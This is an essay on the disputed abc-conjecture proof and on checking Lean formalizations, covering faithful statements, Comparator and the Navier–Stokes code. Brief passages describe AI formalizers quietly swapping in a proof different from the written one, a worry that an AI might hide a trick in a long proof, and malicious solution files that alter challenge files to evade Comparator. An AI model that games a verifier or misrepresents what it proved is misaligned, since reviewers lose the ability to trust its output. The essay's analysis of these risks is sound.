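In the sum 3 + 125 = 128, the number 125 is 5³ and 128 is 2⁷, so the only primes involved are 2, 3 and 5. Mathematicians call the product of these distinct primes, here 30, the radical. The sum is rarely larger than the radical. In 4 + 11 = 15, for example, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, and the radical is 330. The quality of a triple of numbers like these is the logarithm of the sum divided by the logarithm of the radical. It is log 128 / log 30, or about 1.43, for the first triple and about 0.47 for the second.

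David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé proposed the abc conjecture in 1985. It concerns positive whole numbers a and b with no common prime factor, and their sum c. The conjecture is that for every ε > 0, only finitely many of these triples have a quality above 1 + ε, meaning that c > r¹⁺ᵋ, where r is the radical of abc (the product of its distinct prime factors).

The threshold can't be 1, because the triples 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ all have quality above 1. The middle number is a multiple of 8, and the radical counts the factor 2 only once, so the distinct primes of 9ⁿ − 1 multiply to at most a quarter of it. The only other prime in the triple is 3, so the radical is less than three quarters of the sum, 9ⁿ. If the conjecture is true, the qualities of these triples approach 1 as n grows.

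Raising a number to a high power makes it much larger without changing its radical, so the conjecture limits how often two high powers can add up to a third. Suppose, for example, that the sum c were always smaller than the square of the radical. If aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, the sum is cⁿ and the radical is at most abc, which is less than c³. Then cⁿ would be less than c⁶, so n could be at most 5. That would prove Fermat's Last Theorem for every exponent above 5.

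No search can settle the conjecture, because it allows finitely many exceptions to each threshold and no single triple could refute it.

### A theory that few people could read

Mochizuki's proof spans four papers, totaling about 720 pages as published. They develop what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT) and draw on 17 earlier papers that he wrote alone or with colleagues. Other number theorists had never used its main objects, such as Hodge theaters and Frobenioids. Readers had to learn the theory before they could judge whether a lemma was plausible, with no assurance that the effort would be worthwhile.

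Three months after the papers appeared, the mathematician O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that Mochizuki did not yet have a proof, because an argument is a proof only when it readily convinces other mathematicians. She thought it was the author's job to convince them, and that they had no duty to try to understand. Many specialists in neighbouring fields did try, at a 2015 workshop in Oxford where they read and presented Mochizuki's papers. Kiran Kedlaya of the University of California, San Diego, recalls in ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) that he found the workshop enlightening but that it brought no breakthrough.

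### The inequality the proof needs

Mochizuki first turns the problem into one about elliptic curves, such as the Frey curve. Each curve has a height H, which stands in for log c, and a second number D, which stands in for the logarithm of the radical. The conjecture follows if H is at most D, apart from small errors.

Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, explains the strategy with a simpler model. The model has two copies of ordinary arithmetic and matches each number x in the second copy with its power xᴺ in the first. This matching preserves multiplication but not addition. With N = 2, 2 × 3 = 6 becomes 4 × 9 = 36, which is true, but 1 + 1 = 2 becomes 1 + 1 = 4, which is false. Because the logarithm of xᴺ is N times the logarithm of x, a height of H in the second copy corresponds to N × H in the first.

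Now suppose you could show that these two heights are nevertheless equal, up to some small error E. Then N × H would be at most H + E, so H would be at most E/(N − 1). If N is 10 and E is 18, H is at most 2. The theory aims to justify that comparison by rebuilding one copy's addition from the multiplication and certain groups of symmetries that both copies share. The rebuilding is imprecise, which introduces the error E.

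The actual proof uses many powers at once. For each curve, Mochizuki chooses a prime ℓ and matches a quantity attached to the curve with its powers 1, 4, 9 and so on, up to the square of (ℓ − 1)/2. He describes the rebuilt object in Theorem 3.11 of the third paper. Corollary 3.12 then states that, apart from smaller terms, −Q is at most the average of j × D − j² × Q over j from 1 to (ℓ − 1)/2, where Q is 3H/ℓ.

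When ℓ is 7, j takes the values 1, 2 and 3. The average of j is 2 and the average of j² is 14/3, so the inequality is −Q ≤ 2D − (14/3)Q. This gives Q ≤ 6D/11, and therefore H ≤ 1.27D. When ℓ is 101, the same calculation gives H ≤ 1.0012D. As ℓ grows, the coefficient of D approaches 1, as the conjecture requires. The strength of the inequality comes entirely from the factor j², which makes the right side subtract far more than one Q.

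### Scholze and Stix's objection

In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German number theorists, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They left convinced that "there is no proof". In *Why abc is still a conjecture* (2018), they argue that the reasoning behind Corollary 3.12 supports only a version without the factor j². For ℓ = 7 that version is −Q ≤ 2D − Q, which simplifies to 0 ≤ 2D. This holds for every curve and gives no information about H.

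Scholze and Stix base their objection on the theory's many Hodge theaters, which are packages of data about the curve. They point out that each package and the curve determine each other, so the packages are interchangeable, and they saw no reason not to treat them as identical. But each package has its own number line for recording sizes, and the proof compares sizes from different packages, so it needs rules for converting between the lines. If you follow the conversions around a loop, every size comes back multiplied by j², as if you had changed dollars into euros, then yen, then dollars, and ended up with nine times as much. The conversions agree only if you drop j², which makes the inequality empty.

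Scholze and Stix had drastically simplified the theory to make this argument, and they gave four reasons why that was fair. Mochizuki had accepted some of the simplifications in Kyoto. The discussions there had been only slightly more sophisticated than the simplified version, and he had agreed that this did not obscure the ideas. He could not convince them that the remaining simplifications were wrong. They were also certain that the problem would persist with every subtlety restored. These reasons rest on their discussions with Mochizuki and their own confidence, and they did not prove that every version of his argument must fail.

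### Mochizuki's reply

Mochizuki answered that the simplified theory was not his. He holds that the copies cannot legitimately be identified, because the purpose of the construction is to keep them apart. In *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTCH)* (2018), he complains of vague doubts without rigorous proofs, or even sketches of proofs. He later wrote that the only justification he and his colleagues had found for identifying the copies was "I don't see why not", in a passage reproduced in *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, a post on the mathematician Peter Woit's blog.

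Mochizuki is right that the matching itself involves no contradiction. You can pair every length on one ruler with its square on another, as long as you remember that the rulers are different. But the proof has to end with an inequality between two sizes on the same ruler, since otherwise it gives no bound on H. That step requires a justification for no longer distinguishing the rulers.

Reciprocity Project's post *The Problem With Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* is by a writer who visited Mochizuki several times and came to agree with Scholze and Stix. It compares the labels to a Mathematica command that stops the program from evaluating an expression, so that 2 + 2 = 5 causes no error. The comparison is unfair to the matching, which is a legitimate map and not a false equation, but it does capture what the critics fear about the last step, where the evaluation has to happen.

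### Publication in Kyoto

The *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* accepted the four papers on 5 February 2020, according to Mochizuki's *Essential Logical Structure of Inter-universal Teichmuller Theory*, and published them in 2021. Mochizuki was the journal's editor-in-chief and works at the institute it belongs to. Because of this conflict of interest, the journal set up a separate editorial board for the papers under Masaki Kashiwara and Akio Tamagawa, and kept Mochizuki out of the refereeing.

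This arrangement keeps an author from choosing the referees or approving the paper. It does less to address the fact that most of the people best able to read these papers had learned the theory from Mochizuki. Two of his colleagues at the institute ran the review process. Scholze, reviewing the published version for the database zbMATH, wrote that it did not address his concerns.

Journal acceptance therefore changed few minds. In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025), Mochizuki counts five papers on the theory in two peer-reviewed journals and says mathematicians have verified it countless times. Supporters also build on the theory. *The inter-universal Teichmüller theory and new Diophantine results over the rational numbers* (2025) contains an explicit bound of the kind abc predicts. For ε = 0.1, the product abc is at most its radical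 to the power 3.3 whenever abc has more than about 40,000 digits. An earlier bound of this type applied only to numbers with roughly 10³² digits.

Results like this show that the theory has active users, but they are weak evidence for Corollary 3.12. Most number theorists expect the abc conjecture to be true, so even a faulty derivation would probably give true bounds.

### Joshi's third position

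Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, thinks both sides are wrong. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), he agrees with Scholze and Stix that the published proof is incomplete. The averaging in Corollary 3.12 needs many distinct versions of arithmetic, and Joshi says Mochizuki asserted their existence without proving it. But he rejects Scholze and Stix's conclusion that no such versions exist.

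Joshi claims to construct different versions of arithmetic from the p-adic numbers. For each prime p, the p-adic numbers form a number system in which two numbers are close if a high power of p divides their difference. One can enlarge this system until every polynomial equation has a solution, and the result can take many inequivalent forms. Joshi treats each form as a different version of arithmetic, and says that the factor j² then appears as Mochizuki wanted. He concludes that his papers and Mochizuki's together prove the abc conjecture.

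Mochizuki, whose theory Joshi says he has completed, dismissed the work. In his October 2025 report, he likens Joshi's preprints to the hallucinations of a chatbot and notes that Joshi has published nothing in the two relevant specialities. Joshi's lack of publications there doesn't show which step fails. In his June 2024 *Report on Scholze Stix Mochizuki Controversy*, Joshi complained that many specialists had kept their distance.

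Other experts' silence about Joshi's repair does not refute it, but only its author vouches for it, much like Mochizuki's papers in 2012. Joshi's claim that Mochizuki's published papers lack the argument they need carries more weight, because Scholze and Stix agree with it despite disagreeing with him about almost everything else.

### Two attempts to use Lean

Mochizuki himself now promotes formal proof. In a 2025 report he calls Lean fundamentally important for the theory, and in an April 2026 progress report he sets out five stages for formalizing it. Stage 1 derives Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11, and Stage 2 proves Theorem 3.11 from the first two papers. The remaining stages cover those two papers, the earlier work they rest on and the final numerical estimates. At the time of the progress report, he and his colleagues were early in Stage 1.

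They had written what he calls skeletal Lean code for the end of that stage. He splits the derivation in two by inserting an intermediate result, "Theorem 3.11.5", which is not in the papers, and the code covers only the part from there to Corollary 3.12. He had not released the code because it was still missing too many details for general readers.

Mochizuki regards the logic as simple. He wants a precise record of it that critics cannot misread, and says verifying it is not his main aim. He says mathematicians won't study the papers without some confidence that the theory is correct, and can't gain that confidence without studying the papers. Code that a machine accepts in a fraction of a second might break this circle, but only if the code proves the disputed comparison instead of assuming it.

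A second group, Project LANA (short for "Lean for ANAbelian geometry"), had been working in secret since autumn 2023. Fumiharu Kato leads the project, which belongs to ZEN University, an online university in Japan. Its core members include Kedlaya, Hoshi, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz. Commelin and Topaz had led the formalization of the theorem that Scholze suspected only he and Clausen had ever read carefully. When asked whether Lean should be used on IUT too, Commelin said only if experts on the theory took part.

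The group spent more than a year discussing the theory, which Hoshi explained to the others at meetings in four countries. When they announced the project in March 2026, Topaz reported that they had kept returning to one point, which they could now state precisely enough for Lean but could not get past. Hoshi wrote that many members felt an "insurmountable wall" between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, and he blamed his own explanations.

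The interim report followed on 17 July. As ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) summarizes it, the difficulty is that the proof calculates the size of the same object twice, once directly and once through Mochizuki's algorithm, which starts from the data that the copies share and allows a range of possible outputs. If the direct answer is one of those outputs, it can't exceed their upper limit, and the inequality follows. Mochizuki calls the two calculations "tautologically equivalent". LANA found that the papers do not clearly explain why they are equivalent, or how to identify one particular output with the data that went in.

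LANA agrees only in part with Scholze and Stix, according to its report's section on their objection, which a reader quotes under Woit's blog post *Various and Sundry* (2026). The group agrees that the conversions around the loop do not match, and that allowing for the mismatch would make the inequality too weak to prove abc. But it understands Mochizuki to be comparing two sizes within a single copy, so the mismatch alone does not refute the proof. The proof then depends on a compatibility condition, labelled (9-1), which the group calls "not manifestly false" but cannot prove.

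Woit reads this as confirmation that the journal published a proof with a gap at the point Scholze and Stix identified, though he says he is not an expert. Kedlaya had taken a different view in March, saying that the apparent inconsistency came from a miscommunication and that the status of the theory was unresolved. Both can be partly right, because Scholze and Stix found where the argument is missing, but their explanation of why the gap can't be filled may apply only to their own version of the theory.

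LANA itself suspended judgement on whether the gap is real or comes from its members' limited understanding, and has announced no verdict since. It plans to keep talking to Mochizuki and to state the remaining questions in a form Lean can handle.

### What a Lean proof would settle

If someone completed a Lean proof of the abc conjecture, nobody would need to decide who had understood IUT. The formal statement needs no Hodge theaters:

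```
theorem abc (ε : ℝ) (hε : 0 < ε) :
    {(a, b, c) : ℕ × ℕ × ℕ | 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ a.Coprime b ∧ a + b = c ∧
      ((∏ p ∈ (a * b * c).primeFactors, p : ℕ) : ℝ) ^ (1 + ε) < c}.Finite := by
  sorry
```

The set contains the triples that break the bound for a given ε, the product over `primeFactors` is the radical, and the last word before the proof means that the set is finite. If someone replaced "sorry" with a proof that used only the three standard axioms, the conjecture would be proved. As with Flyspeck, this would not show that the published text was complete.

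A Lean proof of Stage 1 alone would show only that Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11 as the code states it. People would still have to prove that version of Theorem 3.11 and check that its assumptions do not implicitly include the disputed comparison.

Even so, trying to formalize the proof in Lean would make the disagreement more precise. Lean would keep the copies apart by default, so Mochizuki would not have to defend his labels. To compare the copies, he would have to write down a map between them and prove that it preserves size. He could not substitute a word such as "tautologically" for this proof, though if the proof really was trivial, it should take only a few lines.

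A stalled formalization is much weaker evidence that a proof is wrong than a successful one is that it is right. One commenter on Woit's blog thought the LANA project had found the proof "unformalizable", but the group said only that it could not yet formalize it. Formalizers can get stuck because a step is false, because it is true but the author left out the reason, because they have misunderstood it, or because the library lacks something they need. Claude's first attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem failed, although the theorem is true and its proof is sound.

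To show that Mochizuki's argument fails, someone would have to prove that condition (9-1) is false or derive a contradiction from the assumptions of Corollary 3.12. Lean could check such a refutation as easily as a proof. Even if the argument fails, the abc conjecture might be true, and someone could prove it another way.

AI systems don't remove the difficulty. Anthropic's agents could follow Wiles's proof, but no account of condition (9-1) has convinced anyone outside Mochizuki's circle. A system would have to find the missing argument itself or show that none exists.

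### Who has to explain a proof

Mochizuki often quotes the European Mathematical Society's code of practice, under which mathematicians should publicly claim new theorems only when they can provide full details in a timely manner. He applies this standard to his critics, saying that Scholze and Stix have never published a precise statement, with proof, of how their simplified theory relates to his, and have not accepted his repeated offers of further discussion.

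The complaint has some force against Scholze and Stix's claim that small modifications will not rescue the proof. They supported that prediction with an argument about their own version of the proof and with their confidence that the details don't matter. The complaint has less force against their other claim, that the papers do not justify Corollary 3.12. A reader who makes that claim only has to point to the step and say what is missing. The author then has to supply it, since otherwise anyone could establish a theorem by writing something that nobody managed to refute.

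Katz found the gap in Wiles's proof by questioning a step that Wiles could not fully justify. He did not have to prove that the gap was impossible to repair, and he would not have had to even if Wiles had insisted that the step was obvious.

Readers also owe an author some effort, because they can fail to follow a correct argument, and a week in 2018 may have been too short to rule that out. That explanation is weaker now, because LANA's members wanted to understand the theory, spent well over a year on it and had one of Mochizuki's closest colleagues to explain it, yet many of them still cannot see why the step holds. A mathematician who needs the abc conjecture for a new result should therefore list it as an assumption.

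## Checking that the formal statement says what was claimed

A Lean proof of the abc conjecture would settle the conjecture only if the few lines of Lean that state it match what mathematicians mean by it. Lean can't check that, because the original claim is in ordinary language. A second, independent translation helps if someone proves the two equivalent, since two people are less likely to make the same mistake. A person still has to judge whether the translations are right.

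A person checking the formal statement usually has little to read, even when the proof is as long as that of Fermat's Last Theorem. But they have to know Lean's conventions as well as the mathematics, and some of those conventions differ from the ones used on paper.

### Statements that are easier than they look

Every function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type. Division accepts any two real numbers, so Mathlib needs a value for 1/0, and its value is 0. Subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number, so 2 − 3 is also 0. Lean accepts both of these:

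```
example : (1 : ℝ) / 0 = 0 := by simp
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := by rfl
```

Neither convention leads to a contradiction, because the theorems about division and subtraction account for it. For example, Mathlib's theorem that (a/b) × b = a requires b to be nonzero. But an author who forgets the convention may write a statement that doesn't say what they intended.

The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. One way to express it is that beyond any number N there is a prime p with a different prime q at most 2 away, so that (p − q)² is at most 4. An author might write this in Lean, where ∃ means "there exist" and ∧ means "and":

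```
theorem looks_like_twin_primes (N : ℕ) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, N < p ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ q ∧ (p - q) ^ 2 ≤ 4 := by
  sorry
```

With ordinary subtraction, this is equivalent to the twin prime conjecture. In Lean, p − q is 0 for natural numbers whenever q is larger, so any prime p above N and any prime q above p satisfy the statement. Both exist by Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, and anyone who knows Lean could replace "sorry" with a proof a few lines long. Declaring p and q as integers would have avoided the problem.

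A statement can also be empty, because nothing satisfies its hypotheses:

```
theorem about_nothing (f : ℕ → ℕ) (hf : StrictAnti f) : 1 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

Lean will accept a proof that if f is an infinite, strictly decreasing sequence of natural numbers, then 1 = 2. The theorem is true because no such sequence exists, so any conclusion follows from assuming one does. If the sequence started at 5, for example, the sixth term would be at most 0, and no natural number could be the seventh. Checking which axioms the proof uses won't reveal the problem, because Lean doesn't count hypotheses as axioms. In a longer statement, the contradiction may be spread over several hypotheses that each look reasonable. A good precaution is to prove in Lean that at least one object satisfies all of them.

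Lean users found mistakes like these in a public collection of formal statements of the Millennium Prize problems. One of the problems asks whether a smoothly flowing fluid can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations. In the Lean version, a solution counted as lasting forever if its end time T equalled infinity, but the code declared T to be a real number, so no solution could qualify. The code also let anyone choose the region in which the equations had to hold. If you chose the empty region, the equations held automatically and you could extend any solution to a later time. In the message-board thread *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (Freeman, 2026), Mirek Olšák used these two flaws to prove in a few lines that no solution lasts forever and that no solution breaks down.

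Tomas Skrivan, who had spotted both flaws, worried that an AI system might find such a trick and slip it into the middle of a long, impressive-looking proof.

### How Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is harder to state than Fermat's Last Theorem because its statement depends on a complicated function. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, part of a collection of formal conjectures, reproduces Mathlib's definition, a single line in which arrows meaning "if … then" join three conditions and a conclusion.

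The line opens with `∀ (s : ℂ)`, meaning "for every complex number s". The first condition, `riemannZeta s = 0`, is that the zeta function is zero at s. The second, `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)`, excludes the trivial zeros. Natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so −2(n + 1) runs through −2, −4, −6 and so on. The conclusion, `s.re = 1 / 2`, is that the real part of s is 1/2. The type of number matters here too, because Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, which would make 1/2 equal to 0. The real part of s is a real number, so Lean uses ordinary division.

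The remaining condition, `s ≠ 1` (s is not 1), has no counterpart in the usual sentence. On paper the zeta function has no value at 1, so nobody needs to exclude it, but in Lean the function must have a value there. As Loeffler and Stoll (2025) recall in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, David Loeffler's first announced version lacked this condition. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, another number theorist, pointed out that nobody knew what value the function had at 1 in Lean. If it had been 0, the formal statement would have been false, since the real part of 1 is not 1/2, and an easy disproof of it could have passed for a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis.

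Loeffler and Stoll then worked out that the value is about −0.98, so the original statement had been correct by luck. Mathlib builds the zeta function from a formula that subtracts 1/(1 − s). When s is 1, this term becomes 1/0, which in Lean is 0, so the term that should be infinite disappears.

A reader must also check that `riemannZeta`, whose definition takes several steps, is the zeta function. Mathlib contains proofs that it has the expected properties, such as Euler's formula ζ(2) = π²/6, his product over the primes, and the equation relating the values at s and 1 − s. Only the zeta function has a derivative everywhere except at 1 and equals the sum of 1/nˢ where the real part of s is above 1, so these two properties are enough to identify it, however it is defined.

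Google DeepMind deliberately leaves out a related conjecture about the zeta functions of other number systems. Mathlib defines those functions only by their infinite sums, and Lean sets an infinite sum to 0 when it doesn't converge. The functions would therefore be zero at points such as s = 1/4, where the sum diverges, which would make the obvious formal version of the conjecture provably false.

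### Comparing the proof with a trusted statement

Once a person has read a statement and accepted it, they need to know that the code they receive proves that statement and no other. Lean's developers wrote a tool, Comparator, to confirm this. Its documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, describes two files. The person who has to be convinced controls the first, the challenge file, which might contain only this:

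```
import Mathlib

theorem rh : RiemannHypothesis := by
  sorry
```

Whoever claims to have a proof supplies the solution file, which contains the same theorem with a proof in place of "sorry". A short settings file lists the theorem and the permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones.

The line beginning with "theorem" can match in the two files and still mean different things, because the solution file could come with its own definition of `RiemannHypothesis`, or of the zeta function, hidden in one of thousands of other files. Comparator therefore traces every definition that the statement uses, directly or indirectly, and confirms that each is the same in both files. It then checks the axioms and runs the whole solution through Lean's kernel again. It can also run the solution through nanoda, the separately written kernel that Anthropic used for Fermat's Last Theorem.

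Compiling a Lean file can run other programs, so a malicious solution file could change the challenge file to something easier. Comparator prevents this by building the files in a sandbox, which restricts what they can alter on the computer. This protection is lost if the user has already compiled the solution file outside the sandbox. The user also has to trust the sandbox, the kernel (which can have bugs) and everything the challenge file imports.

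Comparator can't check whether the challenge file states the right theorem. In an example from Lean's documentation, the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. It asks for an answer, true or false, and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to that answer. A solver could give "the Riemann hypothesis" itself as the answer, and Comparator would accept the resulting one-word proof. The documentation therefore requires another check, possibly by a person, whenever the solver supplies a definition.

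### Standards for proofs of open problems

In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), Jason Rute complained that the Lean community had no clear standard for judging a claimed proof of an open problem. He asked for public guidance, more testing of Comparator, and challenge files for many open problems, each importing only Mathlib. With such a file, the person claiming a proof no longer chooses the formal statement. Rute would not rule out extra axioms, since an author might need an earlier theorem that is too hard to formalize, but he thought each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

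The community already had a page of advice on checking whether you have proved what you think you have. Boris Alexeev, who has formalized solutions to open problems, wanted the page to warn explicitly about wrong formal statements, which he considered the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

Timothy Chow thought the formal statements of ordinary lemmas in preprints were harder to check than those of famous conjectures. Many experts will read the formal statement of a famous conjecture. Another participant thought people had already scrutinized Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis thoroughly. For a lemma in a preprint, a single referee who may not know Lean has to judge whether the code and the text agree. OpenAI's 722 papers, published the following autumn, raised this problem on a large scale.

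Even expert reviewers miss wrong statements. Yaël Dillies, who reviews additions to Google DeepMind's collection, admitted in January 2026 to approving some the week before. Many AI companies test their systems on the collection, so simple mistakes tend to be found quickly, although Dillies noted that a company might have an incentive to keep a correction to itself. Eric Wieser suggested adding known results that use the same definitions as the open problems. An AI system would probably prove these long before the open problem, and would likely expose errors in the definitions in the process.

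### The Navier–Stokes statement

After the January discussion, Skrivan wrote a new formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem that follows the Clay institute's official description. The institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. In statements A and B, smooth solutions always exist when no outside force acts on the fluid, either in unlimited space (A) or in space that repeats periodically (B). In statements C and D, solutions break down for some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force, in the same two kinds of space. Skrivan noticed that A and C could both be true, because A covers only fluids with no outside force, while C allows one.

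In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving in a vortex that narrows, stretches and speeds up. The speed grows without limit in a finite time, but the fast region shrinks so quickly that the total energy stays bounded. The hard part was making very large terms in the equations cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth. About 10,000 AI agents working in parallel reached the result 88 hours after the first ones started. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize and check it.

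The documentation for OpenAI's Lean code, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, describes two theorems that hold for every positive viscosity (the fluid's internal friction). In the first, which concerns unlimited space, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. The second is the periodic version. The theorems correspond to C and D, and OpenAI supplies challenge files that others can use with Comparator to check the code.

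A newspaper reader might take "the Navier–Stokes equations break down" to mean that this can happen without an outside force, which these theorems don't show. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* called the force the crux, and took OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of doubt that the result meets the formal criteria. That is speculation, and there is better evidence that the result does meet them: Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

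### A proof that differs from the written one

A formal statement can match the claimed theorem even if the formal proof doesn't follow the written one. OpenAI published both Lean code and a written proof of more than 120 pages, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argued in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean code does not correspond to the written proof and so doesn't confirm it.

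In a school-level example, GPT-6 Astra was given a wrong proof that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and treats both factors as non-negative. This factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 while the polynomial gives 1. When asked to write the argument as a Lean proof, the model returned a correct proof based on the true factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, which shows that the theorem is true but not whether the supplied proof is correct.

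AI systems have a reason to depart from the written argument when they formalize a proof. They try one version after another until Lean accepts a proof of the required statement, so if the written argument fails at some step, they can succeed only by replacing it.

Bastounis and colleagues found two differences of this kind in the Navier–Stokes code. The first is in Lemma 8.6, where OpenAI has to undo a derivative. The lemma bounds the size of the result and its first m derivatives using the derivatives of the original function. In the written proof, m + 4 derivatives are enough, but the Lean version needs m + 5, so its result is weaker.

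The numbers differ because the two proofs use different bounds to sum the waves that make up the function. Undoing the derivative can enlarge a wave of frequency k by a factor of about 1 + |k|. If you control m + 4 derivatives of the original function, the waves in the answer still shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, and these terms have a finite sum over the two-dimensional grid of frequencies. The Lean proof uses a general result that needs the fourth power, so it requires control of one more derivative. The written argument also looks sound, and Bastounis and colleagues do not say it is wrong, but the Lean code doesn't confirm it.

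The second difference is in the proof that two solutions with the same starting flow and force must agree. This proof requires OpenAI to bound an integral that involves the difference between the two solutions. The bound in the written proof depends only on the size of that difference, while the bound in Lean also depends on how quickly the difference varies from place to place. Neither bound implies the other. To get its bound, the written proof cites a theorem from the literature about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof needs only the easy case of that theorem, which it combines with a standard inequality.

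GPT-6 Astra identified each difference in just over three minutes, after Bastounis and colleagues had told it which passage worried them. The researchers then compared the code and the text by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. They suspect many more differences, including in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations (the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity), though they had examined that proof only preliminarily. The two differences show that the written proof still needs referees, but not how much of it the Lean code leaves unchecked.

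### How hard is a faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about translation. They imagine a textbook whose author picks a polynomial equation in n and several unknowns, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation has no natural-number solution. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and notes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, which looks too simple to mistranslate.

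But the remark makes sense only if such an n exists. Suppose the equation is x + y − n = 0. It always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so there is no n without a solution and r is undefined. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation therefore gives n = 0 and r = 1, which turns the meaningless remark into a true theorem, 4 = 1 + 2 + 1, that Lean accepts.

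A faithful translator would have to find out whether n exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can do this for every equation with nine or more unknowns. It would still be impossible with a device that solved the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do that. By making the textbook's definition more complicated, Bastounis and colleagues get questions that are as hard as they like on the standard scale for unsolvable problems. They conclude that no AI system can always either translate a text faithfully or recognise that it can't be translated.

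The theorem is about a translator that must give the right verdict on every possible text, which no human translator could do either. A translator with a more modest goal could reply, as a good referee would, that the author has not shown that n exists, or it could add the existence of n as an explicit hypothesis. Mathematical papers seldom depend on questions like this, so the theorem is poor evidence of how often AI systems mistranslate them.

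Bastounis and colleagues describe a project at Meta, which announced in the spring of 2026 that its AI had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Every line had passed Lean's own checks. Meta had also checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI systems. Meta's paper claimed that 56 percent of the target statements in one book had been formalized, but Jack McCarthy, who went through them, could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. He was one of several Lean users whose complaints Bastounis and colleagues chose to quote, so his book may have been among the worst.

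### What a mismatch costs

None of this casts doubt on the Navier–Stokes theorem. As with Flyspeck, if the formal statement is faithful and its proof is accepted, the theorem is proved, whatever the written argument contains. Bastounis and colleagues agree, writing that the code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct".

But many people need more than the final theorem. A mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 for another equation will probably take the version with four derivatives from the written proof, but Lean has checked only the version with five. Referees can therefore leave correctness to the computer, as de Bruijn hoped, only for results that appear in the code as the paper states them. They still have to check the other lemmas by reading the paper.

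Readers also study a proof to learn its method, and if the written proof is faulty, they would learn one that doesn't work. This problem came up in August 2026 with an AI-written proof that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. Roughly, this means that three complex numbers can describe each point in a way that fits together across the whole sphere. Alpöge had announced the result with a paper of nearly 100 pages that he wrote using Claude, and Alexeev, at OpenAI, formally proved a version of the statement. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Kakaes, in the Quanta column *Transformation*, that the formal proof was making mathematicians confident of the result, but that they had only begun to digest Alpöge's argument and its connection to the formal one.

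Authors could avoid much of this by linking every lemma in a paper to its Lean version and noting any difference, as the Flyspeck team did with its seven-letter codes. A reader who needed Lemma 8.6 could then use the version with five derivatives without checking its proof.

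## Checking the proof checker

Matching every lemma to its Lean version helps only if Lean never accepts a faulty proof. In July 2026 Lean accepted an invalid disproof of a famous conjecture, and so did a separate checker that people run as a safeguard.

### What a reader has to trust

A reader who believes a theorem because Lean accepted it is relying on Lean's logic and axioms not to allow a proof of a falsehood, and on the kernel to apply the rules correctly. The official kernel is a C++ program, so a compiler has to translate it faithfully into machine code. The kernel also depends on a runtime (supporting code that manages memory and handles very large numbers), an operating system and a processor. The screen also has to show the same theorem that the kernel checked.

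Hardware faults are the smallest of these concerns, because a random fault is unlikely to recur on another machine. The mistakes people found in 2026 were in the kernels and compiled code.

Lean's logic is a form of type theory, in which every object has a type, and Lean rejects any expression whose parts don't fit together. Bertrand Russell introduced type theory in 1903 to avoid his paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself exactly when it isn't. Type theory has no way to write down such a set. For mathematicians used to set theory, Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates the usual axioms of set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory. The second translation also assumes that "inaccessible"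 infinite sizes exist, which the usual axioms cannot prove. Few mathematicians expect this assumption to cause a contradiction.

Lean's three standard axioms add principles that mathematicians use without comment. `propext`, which treats equivalent statements as equal, lets a proof replace "n is even" with "n + 1 is odd" anywhere. `Quot.sound` implies that two functions are equal if they agree on every input. `Classical.choice`, with the other two, implies that every statement is either true or false.

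### Calculations outside the kernel

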